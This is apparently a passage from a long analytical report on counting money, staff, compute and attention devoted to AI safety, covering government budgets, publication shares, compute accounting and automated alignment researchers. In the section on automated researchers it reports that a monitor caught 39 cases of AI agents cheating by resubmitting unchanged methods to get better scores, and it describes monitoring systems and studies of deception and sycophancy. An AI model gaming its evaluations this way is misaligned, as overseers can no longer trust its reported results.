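Subtracting harmful spending from the resource total is the wrong way to account for the harm, whatever weight an analyst gives to spillovers. The value of the next safety dollar is roughly S × k/R, where S is the size of the problem, R is the useful work done so far and k measures how easily work makes progress. Research that speeds up dangerous capabilities mainly increases S. If it doubles the expected harm, the next safety dollar is worth twice as much and the scale score rises by 0.6 points. But the research doesn't undo earlier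 safety work, so R stays the same. If an analyst subtracted the spending, the change in the score would depend on the size of the budget and have little to do with how much harm the research causes. Subtracting would also count the harm twice if the estimate of scale already includes the effects of rapid development.

Political campaigns work differently, because the two sides compete directly. Suppose D is spending on a safety law, O is spending against it, and the chance of success is D/(D + O). An extra dollar for the law then raises the chance of success by O/(D + O)². With D at $10 million, the effect depends on the opposition as follows:

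| Opposing spending | Gain in chance of success from another $1 million |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| $10 million | 2.5 percentage points |
| $100 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.1 percentage points |

A little opposition makes the next dollar more valuable, because the result is no longer nearly certain, but a lot makes it less valuable. Neither adding O to the total nor subtracting it would produce this pattern, so the analyst should estimate the effect of opposition on solvability directly.

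A ratio of safety to capabilities spending is still worth reporting alongside the total. Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety among 11,000 employees, or about 28 other employees for each person in safety. Many of those others sell products or run offices, so the number working on capabilities is smaller. If half of the 11,000 worked on capabilities, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff would be about 15 to 1.

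The ratio of safety staff to total staff and the neglectedness score can support opposite conclusions. If the four companies doubled their safety staff to 746 while quadrupling their total staff to 44,000, the ratio would fall from 3.4% to 1.7%, suggesting that safety had become more neglected. But the neglectedness score would also fall, by 0.6 points, meaning that safety had become less neglected. The score correctly reflects diminishing returns, since twice as many people would be looking for good projects. The ratio is more informative about whether safety work is keeping up, especially for tasks such as testing and monitoring that grow with the number and abilities of the models. If those tasks quadruple while the staff only doubles, a larger share goes undone, and an analyst should revise the estimates of scale and solvability to reflect that.

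## Government programmes and publicly funded university research

Governments publish their budgets, so their spending on AI safety should be easier to count than companies' spending. The published figures still need a lot of interpretation, because announcements cover different numbers of years and most of the agencies also do a lot of work unrelated to safety.

### Annual budgets and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before their release and researches ways to make them safer. Mint's *AI oversight*, a newspaper column from September 2026, describes it as the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, with £240 million that it got from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. It would be a mistake to add these together. DSIT, the government department that runs the institute, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £240 million over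 the following four years:

£240 million ÷ 4 years = £60 million a year

The AI Security Institute's £240 million covers four years, which is about £60 million a year, or $80 million at $1.34 to the pound. An analyst who entered the whole sum in one year would overstate the institute's annual budget fourfold and lower a neglectedness score based on it by 1.2 points. The institute's website still lists £66 million per financial year, although DSIT's plan for 2026/27 is 9% lower. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams.

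HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million but doesn't state the period. (The three-year period it mentions applies to a separate £23 million for the AI Economics Institute.) If the £120 million covers the three years from 2027/28, the AI Security Institute will have £100 million a year. If it is all for one year, the institute will have £180 million that year. The difference would change a score based on the institute alone by half a point. Until the Treasury publishes a schedule, it makes sense to use £60 million a year and report the addition separately.

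The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress argue for full funding, puts the last appropriation for NIST's AI work at $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI. Counting the full $55 million instead of the $10 million lowers the neglectedness score by 1.5 points. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) contains a request to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, but Congress decides the amount.

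Staff numbers are easier to obtain than a budget for the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most capable models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Commission, in a reply to the European Parliament, gave a figure of more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. The 80,000 Hours formula for full-time staff gives a score of 7.7 for 140 people and 8.8 for 40.

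Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have institutes. Leaving them out understates total spending, but the error is probably small. At the scoring table's rate of $100,000 per person, the EU office's 140 staff cost $14 million a year, which brings the total for the British, American and European bodies to about $104 million. Adding this to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from philanthropic funders in 2026 lowers the neglectedness score by 0.05 points. Ten more institutes with $10 million each would lower it by only another 0.04. Public budgets matter much more in a narrower count, such as one of spending on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, where governments may supply a large share of the money.

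### Mandates that mix safety with other goals

None of these bodies works only on catastrophic risk. Ministers renamed the UK institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflects a focus on risks to national security and on crime. The institute's website gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment, control and autonomy clearly belong in a total for catastrophic risk. If the budget were split equally among the seven, counting only these three would reduce the total from £60 million to about £26 million and raise the neglectedness score by 0.7 points. Counting only these three is probably too strict, because some research on cyber misuse and safeguards also addresses catastrophes.

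The UK's autumn 2026 budget shows how loosely the term "AI security" can be used in a headline. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts the total for AI security at over £415 million across four items. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

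| Item | Amount | Treatment when scale covers only catastrophes caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Count most of it |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Count most of it |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Count under biological risk |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Leave out or give a small weight |
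| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Leave out or give a small weight |

The biosecurity initiative mostly uses AI to detect biological threats, so it belongs with other spending on pandemics, whoever designs the pathogen. The two cyber programmes use AI to find weaknesses and defend networks. They may limit the damage a misaligned system could do, but they would be useful against ordinary hackers anyway. The five items total £455 million, of which the first two make up £160 million. Counting all five instead of only the first two lowers the score by 0.9 points.

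CAISI's mandate is even further from catastrophic risk. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, a "pro-innovation" centre. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. NIST says the requested $17 million increase is needed for innovation, adoption and market dominance. An analyst who counts all of CAISI's budget would conclude that American safety spending is about to rise 2.5-fold, even if none of the new money pays for safety work.

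Counting work by its stated purpose can also miss useful work. If CAISI tests whether a Chinese model could help someone attack a power grid, the motive is competition, but the result might be as useful as if a safety organisation had run the test.

### Enforcement staff and secret work

The European Commission divides the AI Office into six units, only one of which has "safety" in its name. Others promote robotics or work on AI in health care. The unit for regulation and compliance is the hardest to classify. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists a combined staff of 71 for this unit and the safety unit, with a forecast of about 40 more posts in 2027.

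Officials who check developers' risk assessments aren't doing research, so their work doesn't use up opportunities for technical research. But it may make developers test their models more thoroughly. Enforcement staff should therefore be counted in a total for AI governance but not in one for technical safety. Developers' spending on compliance already appears in company budgets, so adding an estimate of it to the public total would count it twice.

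The range of systems that these officials oversee also matters. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, would have the AI Office supervise many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large platforms. Some of the added staff could therefore be supervising shopping assistants and search engines. Even with the added staff, the office may have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. This recommendation is evidence that additional supervisors would be useful, which a headcount alone can't show.

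Defence and intelligence agencies don't publish most of their work on AI, so public totals leave it out. An analyst can check whether the omission matters by adding a hypothetical $200 million of secret work. This would lower a score based on $1.85 billion by 0.09 points, but a score based on $90 million of government testing by a full point. Secret work also deserves less weight than public work of the same quality, because other researchers can't build on results they never see and may even have to repeat the work.

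### How one contribution enters three totals

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays researchers around the world to study how to keep advanced AI under human control. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million and announced another £12 million in February 2026, when it named the first 60 recipients. The average grant is therefore around £450,000.

The Alignment Project is backed by companies, charities and public bodies, such as the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research money. Most backers haven't published what they gave, but OpenAI has. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026) gives the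 same sum in dollars, which makes it harder to notice that both figures describe one contribution.

Suppose all of OpenAI's money goes to universities. It can then appear in three places:

| Total | Entry | OpenAI's money in it |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending on safety | OpenAI's gift of $7.5 million | £5.6 million |
| Government safety programmes | The Alignment Project, £27 million | £5.6 million |
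| University research on safety | Grants that universities received | £5.6 million |

An analyst who adds the three totals counts the same £5.6 million three times and gets £16.8 million. Regranting adds more entries, such as when a donor gives through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also backs the project. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* explains that UKRI's AI budget includes work UKRI will do on behalf of DSIT, so the same public money could also appear in the plans of both.

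If three totals each included the full £27 million, adding them together would overcount by £54 million, or about $72 million. This changes the score by less than 0.1 points in a broad total of $1.85 billion, but it matters much more in a count of technical alignment grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Counting the Alignment Project once brings this to about $48 million. Counting it three times brings it to about $120 million, which makes the score 0.8 points lower than counting it once.

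The simplest way to avoid counting this money twice is to enter the Alignment Project as one item and subtract known contributions from the backers' own totals. If some contributions are unknown, an analyst can report a range. Once OpenAI's share is subtracted, at most £21.4 million of the first £27 million could still be in other funders' totals.

The £27 million isn't an annual budget either. In February, the government expected a second round to open in the summer, but the Alignment Project now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. If the first 60 projects last two years on average, they will spend about £13.5 million a year until they end.

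### Research councils and universities

In an older example of shared funding, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the US National Science Foundation's (NSF's) Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which supported university research on making machine-learning systems safe. The $111.2 million tally for 2024 listed the two funders separately. If Open Philanthropy had provided half of the NSF's $10 million (an assumption), and Open Philanthropy's own row also included that money, the tally would have counted $5 million twice.

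Current programmes are larger but often less specific. The UKRI strategy commits £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, or £400 million a year. It includes work on explainable AI and systems that keep a human involved in decisions, as well as uses in industry and health care, but has no separate figure for safety. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is more specific, and Transformer puts it at £59 million over its whole duration. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the AI Security Institute also has a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. If the institute pays for these grants out of its £60 million a year, adding them to that figure would count them twice.

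Grant lists omit much publicly funded research. Many universities pay professors' salaries from general funds, so a professor who spends half her time on AI alignment without a grant does not appear in any list of safety funding. Analysts use publication counts partly because they can capture work like hers.

### Safety papers as a share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has made the broadest counts. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, staff first labelled articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to label a larger set automatically, and kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time when marking an article as relevant. It trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

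ETO deliberately used a broad definition that covers robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. But the definition leaves out most public policy research, so ETO's count overstates the amount of research on catastrophic risk and understates the amount on governance.

| Count | Papers examined | Period | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first estimate | About 1.2 million AI articles | 2017–2022 | 2% |
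| ETO, 2025 update | AI articles in its database, including 45,000 on safety | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| ETO, 2026 update | About 2 million AI articles | 2019–2024 | About 3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers on generative AI | To early 2025 | 12.5% |
| Three leading conferences | 55,794 accepted papers | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |

The first estimate comes from ETO's *The state of global AI research*, and the 2025 update from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The 3% is calculated from two newer pages. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, which is 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Dividing 56,000 by 2 million gives 2.8%.

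The apparent rise from 2% to 3% may be partly due to rounding and changes in the database. The first estimate implies about 24,000 safety articles, compared with 45,000 in the next edition, whose period starts and ends one year later. Even with rapid growth in 2023, the extra year is unlikely to explain the whole increase. ETO probably also found more articles from earlier years, so dividing one edition's total by another's would exaggerate growth.

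*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher share, with 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. It looked at leading AI companies and universities, while ETO's total includes everything from medical imaging to self-driving cars.

The conference figures come from a language model that classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, by its title and abstract. Fairness, explainability and truthfulness were counted separately from safety. Even on this narrower definition, the safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not including that year's NeurIPS. About 16% of the 2026 safety papers whose full text was available had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine in 2019. Most of the recent growth therefore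 seems to come from researchers outside the dedicated field, although the check missed some links.

### Why a share of papers isn't a share of spending

A safety share of 3% doesn't mean that 3% of AI research money goes to safety, because papers differ greatly in cost. Let p be the share of papers that are about safety, and let c be the cost of an average safety paper divided by the cost of an average paper on anything else in AI. Then:

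safety share of spending = (p × c) / (p × c + 1 − p)

With p at 3%, the spending share is 3% only if safety papers cost the same as other AI papers. If a safety paper costs a fifth as much, the share is 0.6%. If it costs five times as much, the share is 13%. Applied to UKRI's £400 million a year, these shares range from about £2.5 million to £54 million, a difference of 2.7 points on the neglectedness scale. A theoretical paper may need little more than one person's salary, while an experiment on a large model can also need a lot of computing power, so no single value of c would suit every kind of safety research.

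The conversion is even less reliable for companies, because they don't publish everything they pay for. A laboratory could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and release one technical report, or do extensive safety testing and keep the results private. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of company publications, but acknowledges that this share has a doubtful connection to what the study was meant to find out.

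Categories also change as methods spread. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the rise in papers on training with human feedback from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as a technique from safety research became standard practice. If a classifier still counted all of these papers as safety research, the field would appear to have grown rapidly, although many of the new papers probably aim to make products more useful. If it stopped counting them once the method became standard, safety research could appear to shrink even though the same researchers were doing the same work.

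## Putting money, labour, compute and attention in one unit

To give AI safety one neglectedness score, an analyst has to convert its money, working hours, computing power and public attention to the same unit. The 80,000 Hours scoring table does this for all of these except computing power. It equates $100,000 a year with one full-time worker or 1,000 active supporters, so one supporter counts as $100 a year. The table uses the same rates from the smallest problem to the largest, and 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it chose them.

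### The lowest-column rule

The 80,000 Hours rule is to use the column with the lowest score, which makes a large difference for AI safety. McAleese's count of 1,100 FTEs for 2025 scores 5.9, while the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from funders in 2026 scores 3.5, so the rule gives 3.5. At the table's rate, $1.85 billion is equivalent to 18,500 workers, about 17 times McAleese's count.

This doesn't mean the field has 17 times as much money as its staff can use, because the counts cover different years and the table's price for labour is much too low. Manifund's total for 2025, $566 million, scores 4.5. If a worker costs $480,000 a year, which is plausible for a technical researcher, 1,100 workers cost $528 million and score 4.6, almost the same as the money.

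The rule is a shortcut for adding up the columns and is usually harmless. If two inputs are equally large and don't overlap, using only one of them makes the score 0.6 points too high, and with three the error is just under one point. The rule is more misleading when the largest entry is wrong, because the better entries then don't count. For example, a three-year grant entered in a single year could determine the whole score.

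Adding labour to grants can count the same resources twice, because donors' money pays most of the workers. An analyst who adds $528 million of labour to $566 million of grants gets $1.09 billion, and the neglectedness score falls from 4.5 to 3.9 although nobody has done any more work. The analyst should add only labour that the grants don't pay for, such as that of company staff, professors on university salaries and volunteers. Adding the 110 people at AI companies in McAleese's count, at $480,000 each, lowers the score by less than 0.1 points.

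### Three prices for a year of work

The simplest price for labour is the salary. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report paying human researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. That rate is probably too high for the policy and advocacy staff who make up almost half of the 1,100.

Full cost is wages plus benefits, offices, equipment and everything else an employer buys so that people can work. McAleese's ratios of total expenses to wages (1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 at Redwood Research) include compute, so an analyst who counts compute separately has to subtract it from total expenses first.

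The third price is the donation that an employer would accept in place of a hire. Suppose an organisation spends $480,000 a year on a researcher and would be equally happy to keep her or to lose her and receive a donation of $1 million (an invented figure). Losing her would also save the $480,000, so the organisation values her work at $1.48 million. The table applies each price to 1,100 FTEs.

| Price of labour | Per FTE | 1,100 FTEs | Neglectedness score |
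|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the 80,000 Hours table | $100,000 | $110 million | 5.9 |
| Salary | $300,000 | $330 million | 5.0 |
| Full cost, 1.6 times salary | $480,000 | $528 million | 4.6 |
| Full cost, 3.3 times salary | $990,000 | $1.09 billion | 3.9 |
| Accepted donation plus saved cost | $1.48 million | $1.63 billion | 3.6 |

With an average salary of $150,000, the salary and full-cost scores would each be 0.6 points higher.

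Labour is best priced at full cost in a total that also includes grants, because grants have to cover full costs. The donation an employer would accept in place of a hire is more useful to someone choosing between taking a job and donating part of a salary from elsewhere, but it is a poor basis for a resource total because it depends on how rich the employer is. If a funder doubled every safety organisation's budget, another dollar would do less for each of them, so they would demand larger donations to give up a hire. The field's labour would then appear more valuable, even though the same 1,100 people were doing the same work.

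Replaceability causes the opposite problem. An employer whose second-choice candidate is almost as good would give up the first choice for very little money, but whoever takes the job still does a year's work. A survey of employers would therefore have to specify the period, whether the employer keeps the saved salary, and whether it could hire somebody else. It would also have to ask about each role separately. Muehlhauser claims that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars go unspent for a year. This implies a very high price for grantmakers, but it would be absurd to apply that price to everyone in the field.

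### Compute at market price and at internal cost

A company that owns its chips pays for hardware, electricity and buildings, while a non-profit that rents the same chips also pays the owner's profit. If an hour on one chip costs the company $1.20 and rents for $2 (both figures are invented), using one figure instead of the other changes a score based on compute by 0.4 points. McAleese priced company safety teams at roughly what donors would have paid to run them as non-profits, and the equivalent for compute is the rental price.

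A bigger problem has been that companies didn't publish how much compute they used for safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that they should, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* puts safety work at about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and research driven by AI at about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that 6–12% went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The 6% figure is less risky to use because both accounts give it as a figure for safety.

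To convert this share into dollars, an analyst needs to know how much Anthropic spends on research compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but much of that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If Anthropic did the same, its safety compute would cost:

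$10 billion × 50% × 6% = $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year

Counting chips gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, a common type of AI chip, in December 2025. Half of 6% of that is 35,700 chips, which would cost about $625 million a year at $2 an hour each. Growth explains part of the difference, since Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year.

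Both figures are higher than the $528 million estimated above for the whole field's labour. Adding $1.2 billion to Manifund's $1.85 billion would lower the neglectedness score by 0.4 points. But the 6% comes from a single week, so the annual share could be quite different.

### Compute that a company only promised

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never got close to that share and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people, in May 2024. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to him,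 but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI's secured compute had been worth $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the team would have received $200 million, $50 million or $10–20 million in the first year, depending on the reading. A neglectedness score based on the highest figure would be 2.6 points below one based on the lowest.

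Tech Brew cites a *New Yorker* report that the team received only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. An analyst who used the promised 20% would have overstated the team's compute at least tenfold, and by more after adjusting for the age of the chips.

The promise also covered a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, so a fifth of what it had at the end of 2023 was only about 1.2% of what it had two years later. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, "20% of compute" would soon have been a very misleading description. An analyst should count compute only once a team has used it, and should always state the total that a percentage refers to.

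OpenAI's more recent 20% figure for safety monitoring overhead, which Constantin reported in August 2026, needs the same care. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is extra compute on top of the model use that OpenAI monitors, and that it varies with the workload. It isn't a fifth of the company's chips, budget or researchers. If monitored use took 30% of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 6% to the total. The system uses cheap detectors to check a model's internal activity as it generates text, then passes suspicious cases to AI agents that investigate. This is useful protection, but most of the extra compute goes to repeating the same checks, which doesn't use up research opportunities. Monitoring compute should therefore be reported separately from research compute.

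### What the automated researchers did

AI agents now do some alignment research. Chen and colleagues' study, which Anthropic released in August 2026, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours searching in parallel for training methods that would reduce the problem.

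An agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and the evaluators rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

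Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether one compares averages or best results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas 20%, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better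 than the best human one.

### Counting agents by cost, output or human equivalents

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours on each of ten failures would cost at most $9,600, excluding the chips used for training. Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), included those chips and reported a cost of $22 an hour. Measured by cost, such studies add very little to the resource total.

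Counting agent-hours as if people had worked them greatly changes the score. Ghaffary reports that more than 30,000 agents do research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. If 30,000 ran all year, they would work 263 million hours, as much as 131,000 people working 2,000 hours each. If safety's share of this work matched its 6% share of compute, the safety work would equal that of 7,900 full-time workers, seven times McAleese's total. These workers alone would give a score of 4.2. At $4 each, the same hours would cost $63 million and give a score of 6.4.

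An agent-hour isn't worth a human hour, though. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured, according to the company. If an agent-hour replaced six minutes of human work, the 7,900 would become 790, and if it replaced one minute, about 130.

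To measure this rate, researchers could give people and agents the same task, let both revise their work, and record how many hours each needed to reach the same result. Neither of Anthropic's studies provides such a figure. In the earlier one, two researchers spent a week on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents closed 97% in another five days. The people never reached that level, so their hours to reach it can't be compared with the agents'. The agents' best method then produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Estimates of how much human work the agents replaced could therefore range from a great deal to almost none, depending on which result is used.

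The agents' output is even harder to use as a measure. They produced 1,601 methods in the August study, but 98% of those for sycophancy were variations on one published technique. A monitor also found 39 cases of cheating, most of which involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns of a more serious problem, which is that much of alignment research is hard to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Counting output would record those errors as progress, and a company relying on the work might be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't.

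Cost is the best of the three measures for a total in dollars, and logarithmic returns give a reason to use it. Suppose agents make all research ten times cheaper. This year's money then buys ten times as much work and uses up more opportunities, but the next dollar also buys ten times as much. The two effects cancel out, and the next dollar is still worth k/R, with R measured in dollars. The argument doesn't hold for a donor who can pay only for human researchers at $150 an hour. The agents have used up some of this donor's opportunities without letting the donor's money buy more work, so the donor needs an estimate of human equivalents.

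### Attention

The table's third column implies that an active supporter does a thousandth of a full-time job, or about two hours of work a year. That is a reasonable guess for someone who writes to a politician and goes to one meeting, but far too high for someone who only tells a pollster that AI worries them. Suppose 10 million people are worried and 1% of them do anything about it. Counting all of them gives a score of 4, while counting only the active ones gives 8. 80,000 Hours doesn't define "active", so an analyst could reach either score from the same poll.

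The lowest-column rule makes this worse. If the problem also had $100 million a year and 1,000 staff, both columns would score 6. An analyst who counted all 10 million people as supporters would use the supporters column's score of 4 and ignore the money and staff.

Media coverage has no column. Pricing it at what the same space would cost as advertising would count reports about an AI system that caused damage, which aren't work on the problem, and articles that mock the risk, which may set that work back. Coverage that a campaign group's press officers obtained is also partly the result of salaries already in the total, so counting both would count the same effort twice.

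Legislators' time is different because money can't easily produce more of it. A three-hour hearing with ten legislators takes 30 hours of their time, which might cost $3,000 in salaries. Campaigners would pay many times that for the hearing if they could, so $3,000 is far too low. But valuing the hearing at what they would pay brings back the problem with accepted donations, because the value would rise with their budgets.

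More attention can also make other work more valuable. Once legislators want to regulate AI, another campaign to persuade them achieves less, but a well-drafted bill or a reliable test achieves more. Adding attention to the total would lower the estimated value of all three. It is better to report attention separately and use it to judge how solvable each kind of work is.

### Why a single sum fails when one input is scarce

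Converting everything to dollars assumes that inputs can replace each other, so that enough money in one column makes up for a shortage in another. Often they can't. Suppose each research project needs one researcher, at $300,000 a year, and $500,000 of compute:

number of projects = the smaller of (researchers) and (compute budget ÷ $500,000)

Two fields can then have the same total and opposite needs.

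| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 ($300 million) | 200 ($60 million) |
| Compute | $100 million | $340 million |
| Total | $400 million | $400 million |
| Projects completed | 200 | 200 |
| Extra projects from $1 million of salaries | 0 | 3.3 |
| Extra projects from $1 million of compute | 2 | 0 |

Both fields have a sum of 4.8. In Field A, 800 researchers have no compute for a project, so hiring more people achieves nothing. Field B has the compute but needs people. The Superalignment team may have been in a similar position to Field A, since Kahn's sources said a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

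The lowest-column rule does especially badly here because it scores a field by its most plentiful input, while the scarcest one limits progress. In Field B, the compute budget scores 4.9 and the 200 researchers score 7.4. The rule gives the field 4.9, so a researcher considering joining would conclude that it is fairly crowded, even though it is short of researchers.

Real projects are more flexible than this, since researchers with few chips can run smaller experiments or work on theory. If progress is instead proportional to √(L × C), where L is spending on labour and C is spending on compute, every dollar adds some progress. But in Field A, where L is three times C, another dollar of compute still adds three times as much progress as another dollar of salary, and the sum of L and C doesn't show this either.

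Cheap agents could change which resource is scarce. *Automated Alignment Researchers* suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research may shift from coming up with ideas to evaluation, which means making sure that experiments are sound enough to trust. If agents produced 1,000 results a month and staff could properly check only 50, doubling the number of agents would not produce any more trustworthy results. Counting those agents as human equivalents would make the field look more crowded, even though the growing backlog would make another qualified reviewer more valuable.

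## Nuclear, biological and climate risk counted by the same rules

Comparing AI safety funding with funding for other risks requires counting the same kinds of spending. Global climate finance was about $2 trillion in 2024, some 3,500 times the $566 million that the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025, but the climate figure includes spending on solar farms and electric cars, while the AI figure includes only grants. Donors gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to slow climate change, or 21 to 33 times the AI grants, so using all climate finance exaggerates the gap more than a hundredfold.

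Counting defence budgets can reverse which problem looks more neglected. The United States has about $24 billion for its nuclear warheads in 2026, which is 43 times the AI safety grants and makes nuclear risk look far less neglected. But donors give only about $35 million a year to reduce nuclear risk, a sixteenth of what they give to AI safety. Experts also disagree about whether the warheads reduce the risk at all.

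### Four levels of comparison

A fair comparison includes the same kinds of money for every risk. Four totals make this possible, each of which contains the one before:

1. The philanthropic total covers grants from donors and foundations for work that aims at the problem.
2. The public total adds government and international programmes whose purpose is to reduce the risk.
3. The private total adds what companies and households spend in order to reduce the risk.
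4. The weighted total adds indirect effort, multiplied by its relevance weight.

Spending that works against reducing the risk goes on a separate line, outside all four, because subtracting it would misstate how far returns have diminished. Spending also needs its own line if experts disagree about whether it reduces or increases the risk.

No single level suits every comparison. The philanthropic total makes nuclear risk look almost entirely neglected, although governments have worked on it for decades. The weighted total leaves out the least but depends most on guesswork. It makes sense to report all four totals to see whether the ranking changes. At every level, the money counted has to be money spent on the same harm that the estimate of scale measures, which matters a great deal for pandemics and extreme warming.

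### Nuclear philanthropy after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation was the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* reports that the foundation stopped funding the field in 2020 and its last money ran out in 2023. Citing Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, the profile says that annual philanthropy fell from around $50 million to around $35 million, though its summary gives the later figure as $30 million. MacArthur put its own share at about 45%, which would be $22.5 million of the $50 million. If so, other donors have replaced at most part of that money.

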